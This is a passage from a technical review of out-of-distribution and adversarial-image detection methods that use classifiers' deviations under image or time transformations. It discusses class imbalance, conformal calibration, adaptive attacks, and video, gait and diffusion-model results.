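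They measured the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs on a test image and on a transformed copy, averaged over each class. In all three versions, the divergence was larger for smaller classes. The network had thousands of examples in which rotation didn't change the character, but it didn't fully apply this invariance to characters it had rarely seen.

Sampling the rare classes more often late in training reduced the divergence, but a clear gap between large and small classes remained. Zhou and colleagues suggest the gap remained because repeating the same five rotated images adds no new angles. In another experiment, every class started from five original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of those five. The trend was the same, so it came largely from the variety of transformations in each class.

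The deviation test works because the network often fails to extend its invariance to new classes, which have no training examples. The same failure raises the scores of familiar classes with few training examples, so a threshold low enough to catch a new class may also flag many images from a rare one.

Data augmentation should narrow the gap, because the network then trains on every class at many angles. But rotating a class's five characters doesn't create new ones, and the next example of that class may look quite different. Zhou and colleagues left augmentation out to study changes that a program can't easily reproduce, such as different scenery behind an object.

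For changes that are hard to program, they proposed generative invariance transfer. A second network learns to produce altered versions of an image without being told its class, so it can learn lighting changes from common traffic signs and apply them to rare ones. The classifier then trains on the altered images too. On the characters with varied backgrounds and strokes, this made invariance more even across classes. On German traffic signs, it raised accuracy, averaged equally over classes, from 77.3% to 81.4%.

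The generated images were less realistic than the originals and could make the classifier less invariant on large classes, so Zhou and colleagues usually generated them only for small classes. They didn't try to generate rotations, because they knew of no similar network that had learned to do this. The method brought no improvement on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues didn't test OOD detection, so the method's effect on false alarms is unknown.

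Rare classes cause problems for other OOD scores as well. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 with classifiers trained on a version whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, the softmax baseline's false-alarm rate rose from 52.5% on the full dataset to 66.1% on the imbalanced one. For outlier exposure, which also trains the classifier on examples of unfamiliar images, it rose from 14.6% to 34.8%. Part of the increase may come from having less data, since creating the imbalance removes about three-quarters of the training images. But the classifier's features suggest that class rarity also contributes, because the rare horses and ships overlapped heavily with OOD images,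 while the common airplanes and birds did not.

### How an average hides the problem

Suppose common classes make up 95% of familiar inputs and the detector flags 2% of them, while rare classes make up 5% and the detector flags 62% of them. Out of 10,000 familiar inputs:

| Classes | Inputs | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,500 | 2% | 190 |
| Rare | 500 | 62% | 310 |
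| All | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |

The detector has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, but it rejects 62% of images from the rare classes and 2% of the rest. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs. If a clinic that specializes in rare conditions uses the same detector and 20% of its scans come from rare classes, the overall rate rises to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 62%, or 14%.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, found similar differences in a related use of conformal methods. Their classifier lists possible classes for each image, and calibration makes the lists long enough to include the right class 90% of the time. On ImageNet, the lists included the right class for 89.8% of images overall, but the figure was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

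### Calibrating each class separately

One remedy is to give each class its own threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes this for two-class data, where separate thresholds make the conformal guarantee hold for each class. This is harder in OOD detection because the true class of a new input is unknown.

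The detector could instead choose the threshold by predicted class. Suppose horses are rare, and the threshold for squared distance is 0.05 for cats and 0.50 for horses. The X-ray from the earlier example, which the classifier labels a cat, has a squared distance of 0.455, so the detector flags it. But if the classifier mislabels a horse as a cat, the detector applies the cat threshold and may well flag the horse.

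The detector could instead compute a p-value for every class and flag an input only if all of them are below the chosen level. This limits false flags in every class, since one of the p-values always compares a horse with other horses. But the squared distance is the same whichever class the detector compares it with, so this rule is equivalent to using the highest threshold for every input. The X-ray's squared distance is below the horse threshold of 0.50, so the detector would miss it.

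Rare classes also supply few calibration examples. *Classification uncertainty for transient gravitational-wave noise artefacts with optimised conformal prediction* (2024), which calibrates each type of noise separately, points out that small error rates require a bigger dataset. The smallest class in Zhou and colleagues' training sets had five images. Even if all five were used for calibration, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/6, or about 0.17. If the detector flags an input only when its p-value is low for every class, one class this small prevents it from flagging anything.

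Even 20 examples, the minimum for a p-value below 0.05, give an unreliable threshold. With 20, the detector flags an image only if it outscores all of them, so the false-alarm rate averages 1/21, or 4.8%. But there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 scores in the top tenth of its class, in which case the true rate is above 10%. Among 100 classes with 20 examples each, about 12 would have a false-alarm rate more than twice the target.

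As a compromise, Ding and colleagues group classes whose scores have similar distributions and calibrate each group together. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each ImageNet class's coverage and the 90% target:

| Calibration examples per class | All classes together | Each class separately | Grouped classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
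| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With ten examples per class, calibrating each class separately was worse than not separating them. Grouping classes did best or tied for best at every size, although the guarantee then applies to each group and only approximately to each class. The improvement was smaller on iNaturalist, where class sizes vary widely. With an average of 20 examples per class, grouping reduced the gap from 7.0 to 6.4 points.

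Grouping also helps least with classes that have few examples, which need it most. If a class has too few examples to show which group it resembles, Ding and colleagues give it the threshold for all classes together. A user could instead group such classes by something known in advance, such as putting all rare dog breeds together. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) suggests something similar for inputs with missing types of data, pooling similar combinations of missing types when there are too few examples of each. But pooling classes helps only if their scores are similar.

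### Unsuitable transformations

A familiar input can also get a high score because the transformation changes what it shows. Suppose a digit classifier gives an upright 6 a 95% probability of being a 6 and a 3% probability of being a 9, and rotating the image by a half-turn swaps these probabilities. The squared distance between the two probability vectors is about 1.69, close to the maximum of 2, even though the classifier is right both times.

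Calibration keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but it can't make this a good test. If 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the digits and score higher than all the others, the threshold falls among their scores, so the detector flags about a quarter of them and none of the other digits. It also misses any unfamiliar image if turning it upside down changes the output less than turning a 6 upside down does.

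Adding half-turns to the training data doesn't solve this. The same shape would be labeled sometimes as a 6 and sometimes as a 9, so the classifier might give each digit about 50% at both angles. The deviation would then be small, but the classifier could no longer tell the two digits apart. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they added left-right flips to the training data for Japanese characters and traffic signs. Accuracy fell, perhaps because flipped writing doesn't keep its meaning.

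A transformation that preserves the label can still cause false alarms if the network never trained on it. For example, a quarter-turn can cause them for a classifier whose training images show cats only upright.

Rotations other than quarter-turns also damage the image. Turning a square picture within its frame leaves about 7% of the frame blank at 10 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees. The same share of the original picture is cut off at the corners, and the lost part may include a cat's ears or tail. Interpolation adds further errors, as with the 45-degree turns discussed earlier. Quarter-turns avoid both problems. For other angles, a user can hide everything outside a central circle during training and testing. This removes the blank corners but hides 21% of the picture.

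### Objects with no recoverable orientation

A plain ball looks the same at every angle, so transformation prediction gives it a high score, as it does the black square in the earlier example. The high score is useful when the symmetrical object is unfamiliar, but it causes false alarms when balls are a training class.

The same happens with many textures, such as gravel seen from above, because they have no natural upright position. A network that receives both the original and the rotated image, as in Kaur and colleagues' image detector, can avoid this mistake by matching individual stones between the two. It can't avoid it for a plain ball, because the two images are identical.

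### How much the choice of transformation matters

Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, tested three kinds of anomaly detector on 420 tasks to see how much their results depended on the transformations used in training. One kind used transformation prediction. For the results below, each network trained on a single CIFAR-10 class and had to detect either images of another class or altered images of its own class. The AUROCs were:

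| Transformations in training | Another class | Patch erased | Flipped | Colors inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a patch | 50.5% | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Flips | 78.0% | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% |
| Inverting colors | 75.3% | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% |
| Flips, shifts and rotations | 86.3% | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% |

On images of another class, the AUROC ranged from chance to 86.3% depending only on the transformations. Each network was best at detecting the kind of change it was trained on. Yoo and colleagues count altered images as anomalies, but a flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a user may want to accept it. For that user, the 95.9% in the table means the detector will tend to raise false alarms on flipped photographs.

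No single transformation works best for everything. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier results on detecting small defects in manufactured products, where training with rotation gave an average AUROC of 73.1% and training with pieces cut out and pasted elsewhere gave 90.9%. In their own tests, a poorly matched transformation could make a detector worse than one trained without any. When airplanes were the familiar class, training one detector with rotated airplanes made it better at detecting some unfamiliar classes (birds, frogs and deer) but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which had been easy to detect without the rotations.

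Rotation can help distinguish even 6s from 9s. Yoo and colleagues treated 6s as familiar and 9s as anomalies, and trained a network to turn rotated 6s upright. The network also turned 9s into 6s, so the difference between its input and output could be used to detect 9s, with an AUROC of 90.3%. A network trained only to copy its input reached 54.9%.

The best transformation therefore depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which the user usually doesn't have. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes this lack of labeled anomalies as the main obstacle to choosing the settings. Yoo's *DSV* (2023) proposes a measure that uses unlabeled test data to estimate how well a transformation matches the anomalies. On 21 tasks, it chose better detectors than a range of alternatives did, but the measure needs test data that contain some anomalies.

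False alarms are easier to investigate in advance because they involve only familiar inputs. A user can apply each transformation to held-out familiar images and compare the scores by class. If mostly 6s and 9s get high scores under half-turns, the user can drop half-turns before deploying the detector. This check won't show which of the remaining transformations is best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

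### Inputs near a class boundary

Familiar images near a class boundary, such as a blurry photograph that gets 50% cat and 50% dog, can score high under almost any transformation. Comparing probabilities exaggerates this effect. In the table, a transformation changes the gap between the cat and dog logits by 1 in both photographs:

| Photograph | Logit gap | Probability of "cat" | Squared distance |
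|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0 → 1 | 50.0% → 73.1% | 0.107 |
| Clear cat | 4 → 3 | 98.2% → 95.3% | 0.0017 |

The ambiguous photograph scores about 60 times higher than the other one, although the logit gap changed by the same amount in both. Comparing logits directly would give both photographs the same score. A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side is harder to handle, because masking the dog should make the classifier more confident in "cat".

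Flagging ambiguous inputs is useful if a person reviews them, because a doctor who checks a flagged scan may correct a mistake even if the scan is not OOD. It is less useful if the flag is meant to show that the input belongs to no known class. For example, someone who collects flagged photographs to find new species would get many photographs of known species in poor light. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi et al., 2025) gives the example of skin cancer detection, where a system has to distinguish rare but known lesions from unknown ones. Calling a known lesion unknown could mean discarding a correct diagnosis.

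Comparing each input only with calibration examples of similar confidence could separate the two cases. The classifier's confidence is available for every input, unlike the true class. The blurry photograph's deviation would then be ordinary among photographs with confidence near 50%, while the X-ray, which the classifier called a cat with 80% confidence, could still stand out among photographs near 80%. A user who also wants to review ambiguous photographs could flag them separately with the softmax baseline, so that the reviewer knows why each input was flagged.

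## Can the signal catch adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that classifiers mislabel such images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger. The alteration works because the attacker tunes it to the network, usually by calculating how each pixel affects the error.

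Unlike the X-ray, an adversarial photograph of a cat shows something the classifier has a correct label for. It is also almost identical to a familiar photograph, since each pixel may have changed by only a few steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. So if the classifier's output changes when the photograph is rotated or flipped, distance from the training data can't explain why.

### Why a transformation can undo the alteration

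*Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) gives the basic reason the signal might catch adversarial inputs. A good model should tolerate a small transformation of its input, but an adversarial alteration may stop working after the transformation.

Suppose the cat-dog classifier's logit for "cat" is 2 higher than its logit for "dog" on a photograph, both before and after a left-right flip. An attacker changes 1,000 pixels, each in the direction that reduces this gap. If each change reduces it by 0.003, together they reduce it by 3. The gap falls to −1, and the probability of "cat" drops from 88% to 27%.

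Flipping the altered photograph moves each change to its mirror-image position, where the network may respond to it differently. If the network's responses at the two positions are unrelated, about half of the changes then favor "cat" and half favor "dog". They mostly cancel, leaving a typical net effect of only 0.1. The gap returns to about 2, so the probability of "cat" differs by about 61 percentage points between the altered photograph and its flip.

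The cancellation happens only if the network uses different features at the two orientations, as Moskalev and colleagues' digit networks did. A network with built-in invariance would give the same wrong answer after the flip.

Some adversarial alterations survive a transformation. Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found that camera-like transformations usually undid one attack more easily than another, and attributed this to the second attack's larger alterations. The transformations also lowered accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits, so a harsher transformation may undo more attacks but also raise the scores of ordinary images.

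### iDECODe against four standard attacks

Kaur and colleagues tested iDECODe on CIFAR-10 images altered by four attacks, each run against two classifiers, a ResNet and a DenseNet. FGSM changes every pixel once by a fixed amount, and BIM repeats this in smaller steps. DeepFool and CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, look for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer. To detect the altered images, Kaur and colleagues used the same transformation-predicting network as in their main image experiments.

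For the attacks on the ResNet, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty* | 83.5% | 16.2% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality* | 99.7% | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance* | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |
| Odds | 46.3% | 59.9% | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Autoencoders | 97.2% | 94.9% | 78.2% | 74.3% |
| iDECODe, 1 transformation | 93.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
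| iDECODe, 5 transformations | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 95.9% |

The three detectors marked with an asterisk compare an image's features with those of training images, and were also trained on images altered by FGSM. Odds adds noise to the image and measures how the gaps between logits change. The autoencoder method checks how well small networks can reconstruct the classifier's internal features.

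iDECODe did best on DeepFool and CW, while the Mahalanobis detector did best on FGSM and BIM. Its training on FGSM images probably helped with both, since BIM is a repeated version of FGSM. The pattern was similar for the DenseNet, where iDECODe's AUROC with five transformations ranged from 95.0% to 96.2%. iDECODe needed no adversarial images for training, and the same network worked for both classifiers.

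These results are much better than iDECODe's 78.0% on CIFAR-100 with the same transformations. The detector was better at flagging a slightly altered airplane than a picture from a class it had never seen. It may be responding to fine detail, as it may have done with Places365. If so, random noise of the same size might also raise the score, but Kaur and colleagues didn't report that test. The AUROC was also nearly the same for all four attacks, even though they alter images in different ways. Running unaltered photographs through the same software would help rule out a difference in how the images were processed.

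### Detecting attacks from the classifier's own outputs

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, measured a classifier's deviation as the KL divergence between its output probabilities before and after one transformation of the input. Unlike the 2018 detector of Bahat and Shakhnarovich, this score needs no additional trained network.

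They used the CW attack on two CIFAR-10 classifiers and one ImageNet classifier. In the first test, the attacker knew everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The AUROCs were:

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | 93.6% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Change in brightness (gamma correction) | 90.6% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
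| 5% zoom | 93.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% |

Averaging the scores from several transformations, or taking the highest, gave similar results.

The flip score was much less effective at finding the ImageNet classifier's ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 82.3% when an answer counted as wrong only if the correct class was outside the top five. An ordinary mistake often comes from something still visible after a flip, such as a dog's resemblance to a wolf, whereas an adversarial mistake may depend on the exact position of small pixel changes.

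Deviations also clearly added information beyond the classifier's confidence on adversarial inputs. When Bahat and colleagues set the attack to produce more confident mistakes on CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline fell to around chance or below, while the deviation score still worked well. This makes sense because a confident wrong answer that disappears when the image is flipped produces a large deviation.

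Training with flips made no meaningful difference to how well the score rejected errors on CIFAR-10. Bahat and colleagues explain that augmentation teaches a classifier to label both the original and the flipped image correctly, but doesn't necessarily make it give them the same output when it is wrong. In Bahat and Shakhnarovich's later STL-10 experiment, training with flips reduced the benefit of averaging over them, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 result doesn't hold for every classifier and score.

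The best transformation may also depend on the attack. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested transformations against CW, FGSM and BIM, and found that none detected every attack reliably. A network that combined the scores from nine transformations did significantly better than any one of them.

### Attackers who know about the detector

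The attacks in Kaur and colleagues' test targeted the ResNet and DenseNet classifiers and were not designed to evade the separate detection network. The AUROCs of about 96% therefore don't apply to an attacker who knows about that network.

Bahat and colleagues did test informed attackers. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, set its false-alarm rate to 1%, and required each ImageNet photograph to receive a particular wrong label. The table shows how many successful attacks the detector accepted and the average size of the alteration on a scale of 0 to 255:

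| Attacker | Transformation | Temperature | Attacks accepted | Average alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Flip | 1 | 2% | 0.75 |
| Informed | Flip | 1 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Informed | 3% zoom | 1 | 97% | 1.71 |
| Informed | Small shift | 1 | 93% | 1.20 |
| Informed | Flip | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 |
| Informed | 3% zoom | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 |
| Informed | Small shift | 0.15 | 84% | 4.17 |

With the ordinary softmax function, knowing about the detector raised the attacker's success rate against the flip test from 2% to 100%, and the alterations were still too small to see.

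The last three rows use a lower temperature, which is the number the logits are divided by before softmax. With two classes, a logit gap of 1 gives the higher class a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, but 99.98% at 0.12. The lower temperature therefore makes the score depend mainly on the top few classes. With the flip or zoom test at this lower temperature, the detector stopped nearly half of the attacks, and the alterations that got through were large enough to see.

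Bahat and colleagues present this as evidence that their detector is hard to defeat. But visible damage only helps if someone looks at the image, and many classifiers run without anyone checking their inputs. The result also applies only to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Informed attackers who would accept any wrong label succeeded with alterations that people couldn't easily see. Bahat and colleagues consider this kind of attack less interesting on ImageNet, where the wrong label may just be a similar breed of dog.

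The 53% success rate for informed attackers is a lower bound, because a better attack might succeed more often. Other detectors have often looked strong until someone tested them more thoroughly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial images. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses they studied, although nearly all had already been tested against informed attackers. They reduced the detection rate of Odds from a reported 71% to 0%. Odds is especially relevant because it also assumes that adversarial images are less stable than ordinary ones.

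### Why robust detection is hard

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting adversarial images is closely linked to classifying them correctly.

Suppose a system with a detector can handle any alteration of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, either by flagging the altered image or by labeling it correctly. It also accepts and correctly labels the original. One could then build a classifier that labels images correctly after any alteration of up to 4 levels, without flagging anything:

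1. Take the altered image and search all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the label of the image found.

The search always succeeds because the original photograph is within 4 levels. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so its label must be correct.

This search would take far too long in practice. But Tramèr argues that researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust by using more computation, so a detector that implies a much more robust classifier deserves suspicion. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers more robust than the best then known. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's results implied 81% accuracy under alterations for which the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 detectors' tests had used only fixed attacks that didn't account for the detector.

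Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality, two more of iDECODe's rivals, were also among the 12. Odds was not among them but still failed completely against informed attackers, so passing this check doesn't show that a detector is secure. The check can't be applied to iDECODe's published adversarial results because AUROC alone doesn't give the necessary error rates.

### Does a separate network help?

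An attacker who wants to get past iDECODe has to fool two networks, which may be harder than fooling one. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. Its authors left a classifier unchanged and trained a second network to check the classifier's answers. The second network classifies images and doesn't use transformations, but like iDECODe's, it is separate from the classifier.

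They attacked this system and four other detectors directly, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Across three datasets, the softmax baseline, energy, a simplified Mahalanobis distance and a detector based on internal activity accepted 97–100% of the successful attacks. This system's separate network accepted 51–57% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 95.6% when the limit was on the alteration's overall size instead.

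The partial protection came from training the second network against informed attackers. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, removing that training raised the share of attacks that were accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. iDECODe's network had no such training, so its separation from the classifier isn't a good reason to expect it to withstand an informed attacker, and only a direct test could show how well it would.

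### Why the conformal guarantee doesn't help

iDECODe's guarantee covers only false alarms, so it places no limit on the probability of accepting an adversarial input. If an altered photograph scores higher than about half of the calibration examples, its p-value is about 0.5 and the detector accepts it. A detector could accept every adversarial image this way and still keep its false-alarm rate at exactly 4%.

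The proof also no longer applies, because an attacker's inputs don't come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes the same problem for a system that lists possible labels for network traffic, much as Ding and colleagues' classifier does for images. On altered traffic, the share of lists that include the right label can fall almost to zero.

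An attacker might also try to cause false alarms, for example by altering ordinary scans so that a hospital's detector rejects them. The guarantee doesn't cover these scans either, because the alterations change their distribution. Controlling the false discovery rate over a batch doesn't solve the problem, because deliberate changes to the data can undermine that procedure too (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, 2025).

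## Does the idea work for time series, diffusion models and atomic simulations?

Most of the evidence comes from networks that process single photographs. Researchers have also measured deviations from learned equivariance in video and walking data, in diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise), and in models that predict the forces on atoms. The video results are encouraging, and some atomic models deviate more on unusual structures, as we would expect if the idea works. But one diffusion model deviated most on images like its training data.

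### Changing the order of events

Suppose a car's camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of an empty road. Every frame looks ordinary, so a detector that checks frames one at a time will accept all of them. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) instead scores a window of consecutive frames, usually 16. Like iDECODe, which several of the same researchers worked on, it uses transformation prediction.

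The transformations act on time instead of space. For a window of eight frames, they would give:

| Transformation | Order of the frames |
|---|---|
| Identity | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Double speed | 1 3 5 7 |
| Reverse | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Periodic | 1 2 3 4 8 7 6 5 |
| Shuffle | random, such as 3 7 1 8 5 2 6 4 |

The network trains on ordinary driving, where it can learn that cars ahead move smoothly and that the road comes towards the camera. The score is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the transformation the detector applied. Under all five transformations, the score was much higher for videos of skidding cars than for ordinary driving.

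The frozen camera is like the black square that looks the same after every rotation. None of the five transformations changes a window of identical frames, so comparing outputs would find no deviation. Transformation prediction, however, gives an average cross-entropy of at least ln 5, or about 1.61. As with the plain ball, this can cause false alarms, because a working camera in a car waiting at a red light on an empty street records almost the same video.

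### Combining p-values with Fisher's method

iDECODe adds up the errors from several transformations and then computes one conformal p-value from the total. CODiT computes a separate p-value for each transformation and combines them afterwards. For each new window, the detector:

1. draws a transformation at random and measures the network's prediction error;
2. ranks this error among the errors on a set of calibration windows, which gives a p-value;
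3. repeats both steps n times, each time with a new transformation and another set of calibration windows;
4. combines the n p-values with Fisher's method and flags the window if the result is below the chosen level.

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and then works out how often a product that small would occur by chance:

combined p-value = t · (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!),

where t is the product of the n p-values and a = −ln t. One p-value of 0.10 is weak evidence. Two of them have a product of 0.01 and a combined p-value of 0.056, and three have a combined p-value of 0.032. Several mildly surprising results can therefore add up to an alarm.

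Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent. Kaur and colleagues argue that they are, because the detector draws the transformations and calibration windows again each time, and they use this to prove a limit on the false-alarm rate. But all n p-values are computed from the same window, and the calibration windows in the driving experiments always come from the same 13 or 14 drives. The wait at a red light would probably get a low p-value under most transformations, and if the calibration drives happen to be easy, all the p-values will be too low.

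In the extreme case where all 20 p-values for a window are identical, the combined value falls below 0.05 whenever the shared p-value is below about 0.25, so the detector would flag about 25% of familiar windows instead of 5%. Real p-values are less closely related, but even a weak correlation raises the false-alarm rate when there are many of them. If the logarithms of any two p-values had a correlation of 0.1, a standard approximation gives a false-alarm rate of about 7% with five p-values, 15% with 20 and 27% with 100.

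The small number of drives creates a related problem. With 13 calibration windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or 0.071, so a single p-value could never trigger an alarm at a level of 0.05. Fisher's method gets below that limit by treating 20 rankings against the same 13 drives as 20 independent pieces of evidence. A window that came last in every ranking would get a combined p-value of less than one in ten million, but an ordinary drive could also come last every time, because one drive in any group of 14 has to be the hardest for the network.

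Kaur and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate only with five p-values. When they took one window from each of 14 calibration drives, as their proof requires, the rate stayed well below the chosen level. They attribute this to the small number of calibration windows, which makes the p-values coarse and hides any effect of dependence. They then used about 862 windows from 34 drives, and the average rate matched the chosen level. If the five p-values had been identical, the rate at the 5% level would have been 16%, so the dependence was probably mild. They don't report the false-alarm rate for the 20 p-values in their main driving experiments or the 100 in their gait experiment.

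It would be safer to add up the 20 errors first and rank the total, as iDECODe does. The guarantee then holds even if the errors are closely related. But the smallest p-value would again be 1/14, so a user who wants a 5% false-alarm rate would have to record more drives.

### Results on driving and walking

The AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks windows, so these doubts about the false-alarm rate don't affect it. For the first driving test, Kaur and colleagues generated drives in clear daytime weather with CARLA, a driving simulator. They used 20 drives for training, 13 for calibration and 27 for testing. Other software then gradually added rain, fog, snow or darkness to copies of the test drives. They compared CODiT with two detectors that check single frames and one that uses optical flow, which tracks how parts of the picture move from frame to frame:

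| Change | Better single-frame detector | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0% | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| Snow | 97.5% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Darkness | 95.6% | 75.1% | 98.9% |

CODiT also did best on rain. It needed an average of 1.4 windows to detect darkness, compared with 4.1 for the better single-frame detector and 85.4 for optical flow.

These results show that a network trained to judge the order of frames also reacts to changes in how they look. But one frame is enough to recognize fog, so the frozen camera and the skidding cars are better tests of whether the order itself matters. CODiT beat the optical-flow detector on both, and the two single-frame detectors did poorly on the frozen camera.

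The skidding cars came from real videos, and the test used 34 ordinary drives and 100 skids. With five p-values, the AUROC rose with the number of transformations the network had learned, from 84.8–87.7% for three to 88.1–89.6% for four and 90.8% for all five. Each prediction took about 0.003 seconds, so computing 20 p-values one after another would take about 0.06 seconds per window.

The gait experiment used measurements of people's walking, such as the time each stride takes. Sixteen healthy people supplied the familiar data, and 27 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), Parkinson's disease or Huntington's disease supplied the OOD data. Instead of reordering frames, Kaur and colleagues filtered the recordings. A high-pass filter keeps the rapid changes in a recording and removes the slow ones, while a low-pass filter does the reverse. The network had to recognize whether a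 recording was unfiltered, had gone through a high-pass filter, or had a different filter applied to each half of its features. If a patient's strides vary a lot from one to the next, the unfiltered recording may already look like a filtered one from a healthy person.

The comparison was with a one-class support vector machine, a standard anomaly detector, which used how strongly each measurement was related to earlier ones:

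| Disease | Baseline, windows of 16 | CODiT, windows of 16 | Baseline, windows of 20 | CODiT, windows of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 78.3% | 68.6% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Parkinson's | 74.1% | 85.4% | 74.5% | 84.4% |
| Huntington's | 77.0% | 94.2% | 76.7% | 93.7% |

CODiT did much better on Parkinson's and Huntington's disease. On ALS, its AUROC changed by 12 points when the windows became slightly longer, while the baseline's hardly changed. All the healthy test data came from five people, so one person with an unusual walk could change these figures considerably. Another five people supplied the calibration data. With one window from each, no p-value can be lower than 1/6, and the detector combines 100 such p-values.

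### Comparing a diffusion model's outputs

CODiT needs a network trained to predict transformations. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) instead compares outputs directly, using a diffusion model already trained for another purpose.

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to images and has a network predict the noise. The noisy image is

x = √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise,

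where α is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot. Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − α) gives the score s(x), which points in the direction that would make the noisy image more like the training images. This use of "score" is separate from the OOD score.

The score has one value for each pixel and color, so it should move with the picture. If the training images are as common in one orientation as in another, the ideal score is equivariant, and rotating the noisy image should simply rotate the score. GEPC transforms the noisy image, runs the network, transforms the output back, and compares it with the output for the untransformed image:

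R(x, g) = ‖g⁻¹(s(g(x))) − s(x)‖²,

where g⁻¹ undoes the transformation g. Suppose an image has two pixels and g swaps them. If the network gives (0.5, −0.2) for the image and (−0.1, 0.4) for the swapped image, swapping the second output back gives (0.4, −0.1). The two outputs differ by 0.1 at each pixel, so R is 0.02. GEPC then divides by the size of the original output, here 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, to get a relative deviation of 0.07.

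The detector averages this over seven transformations (the identity, two flips, a quarter-turn, a half-turn and two one-pixel shifts) and over two noise levels. This takes 16 runs of the network per image, or about 70 milliseconds on a laptop's graphics processor. It then estimates from familiar images how common each amount of deviation is, and flags images whose deviation is rare.

### The deviation had the wrong sign

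Rouzoumka and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. They used the same model for all nine pairs of datasets, even when the familiar data were CIFAR-10 photographs or SVHN house numbers. In those cases, they used the familiar images only to choose the noise levels and calibrate the detector.

The table compares GEPC with the relative deviation alone, before calibration, and with MSMA, an older method based on the size of the score at several noise levels:

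| Familiar | OOD | GEPC | Deviation alone | MSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 84.2% | 13.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 55.4% | 53.8% | 61.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 91.1% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 89.7% | 91.8% | 98.0% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.03% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 100% | 0.02% | 99.6% |
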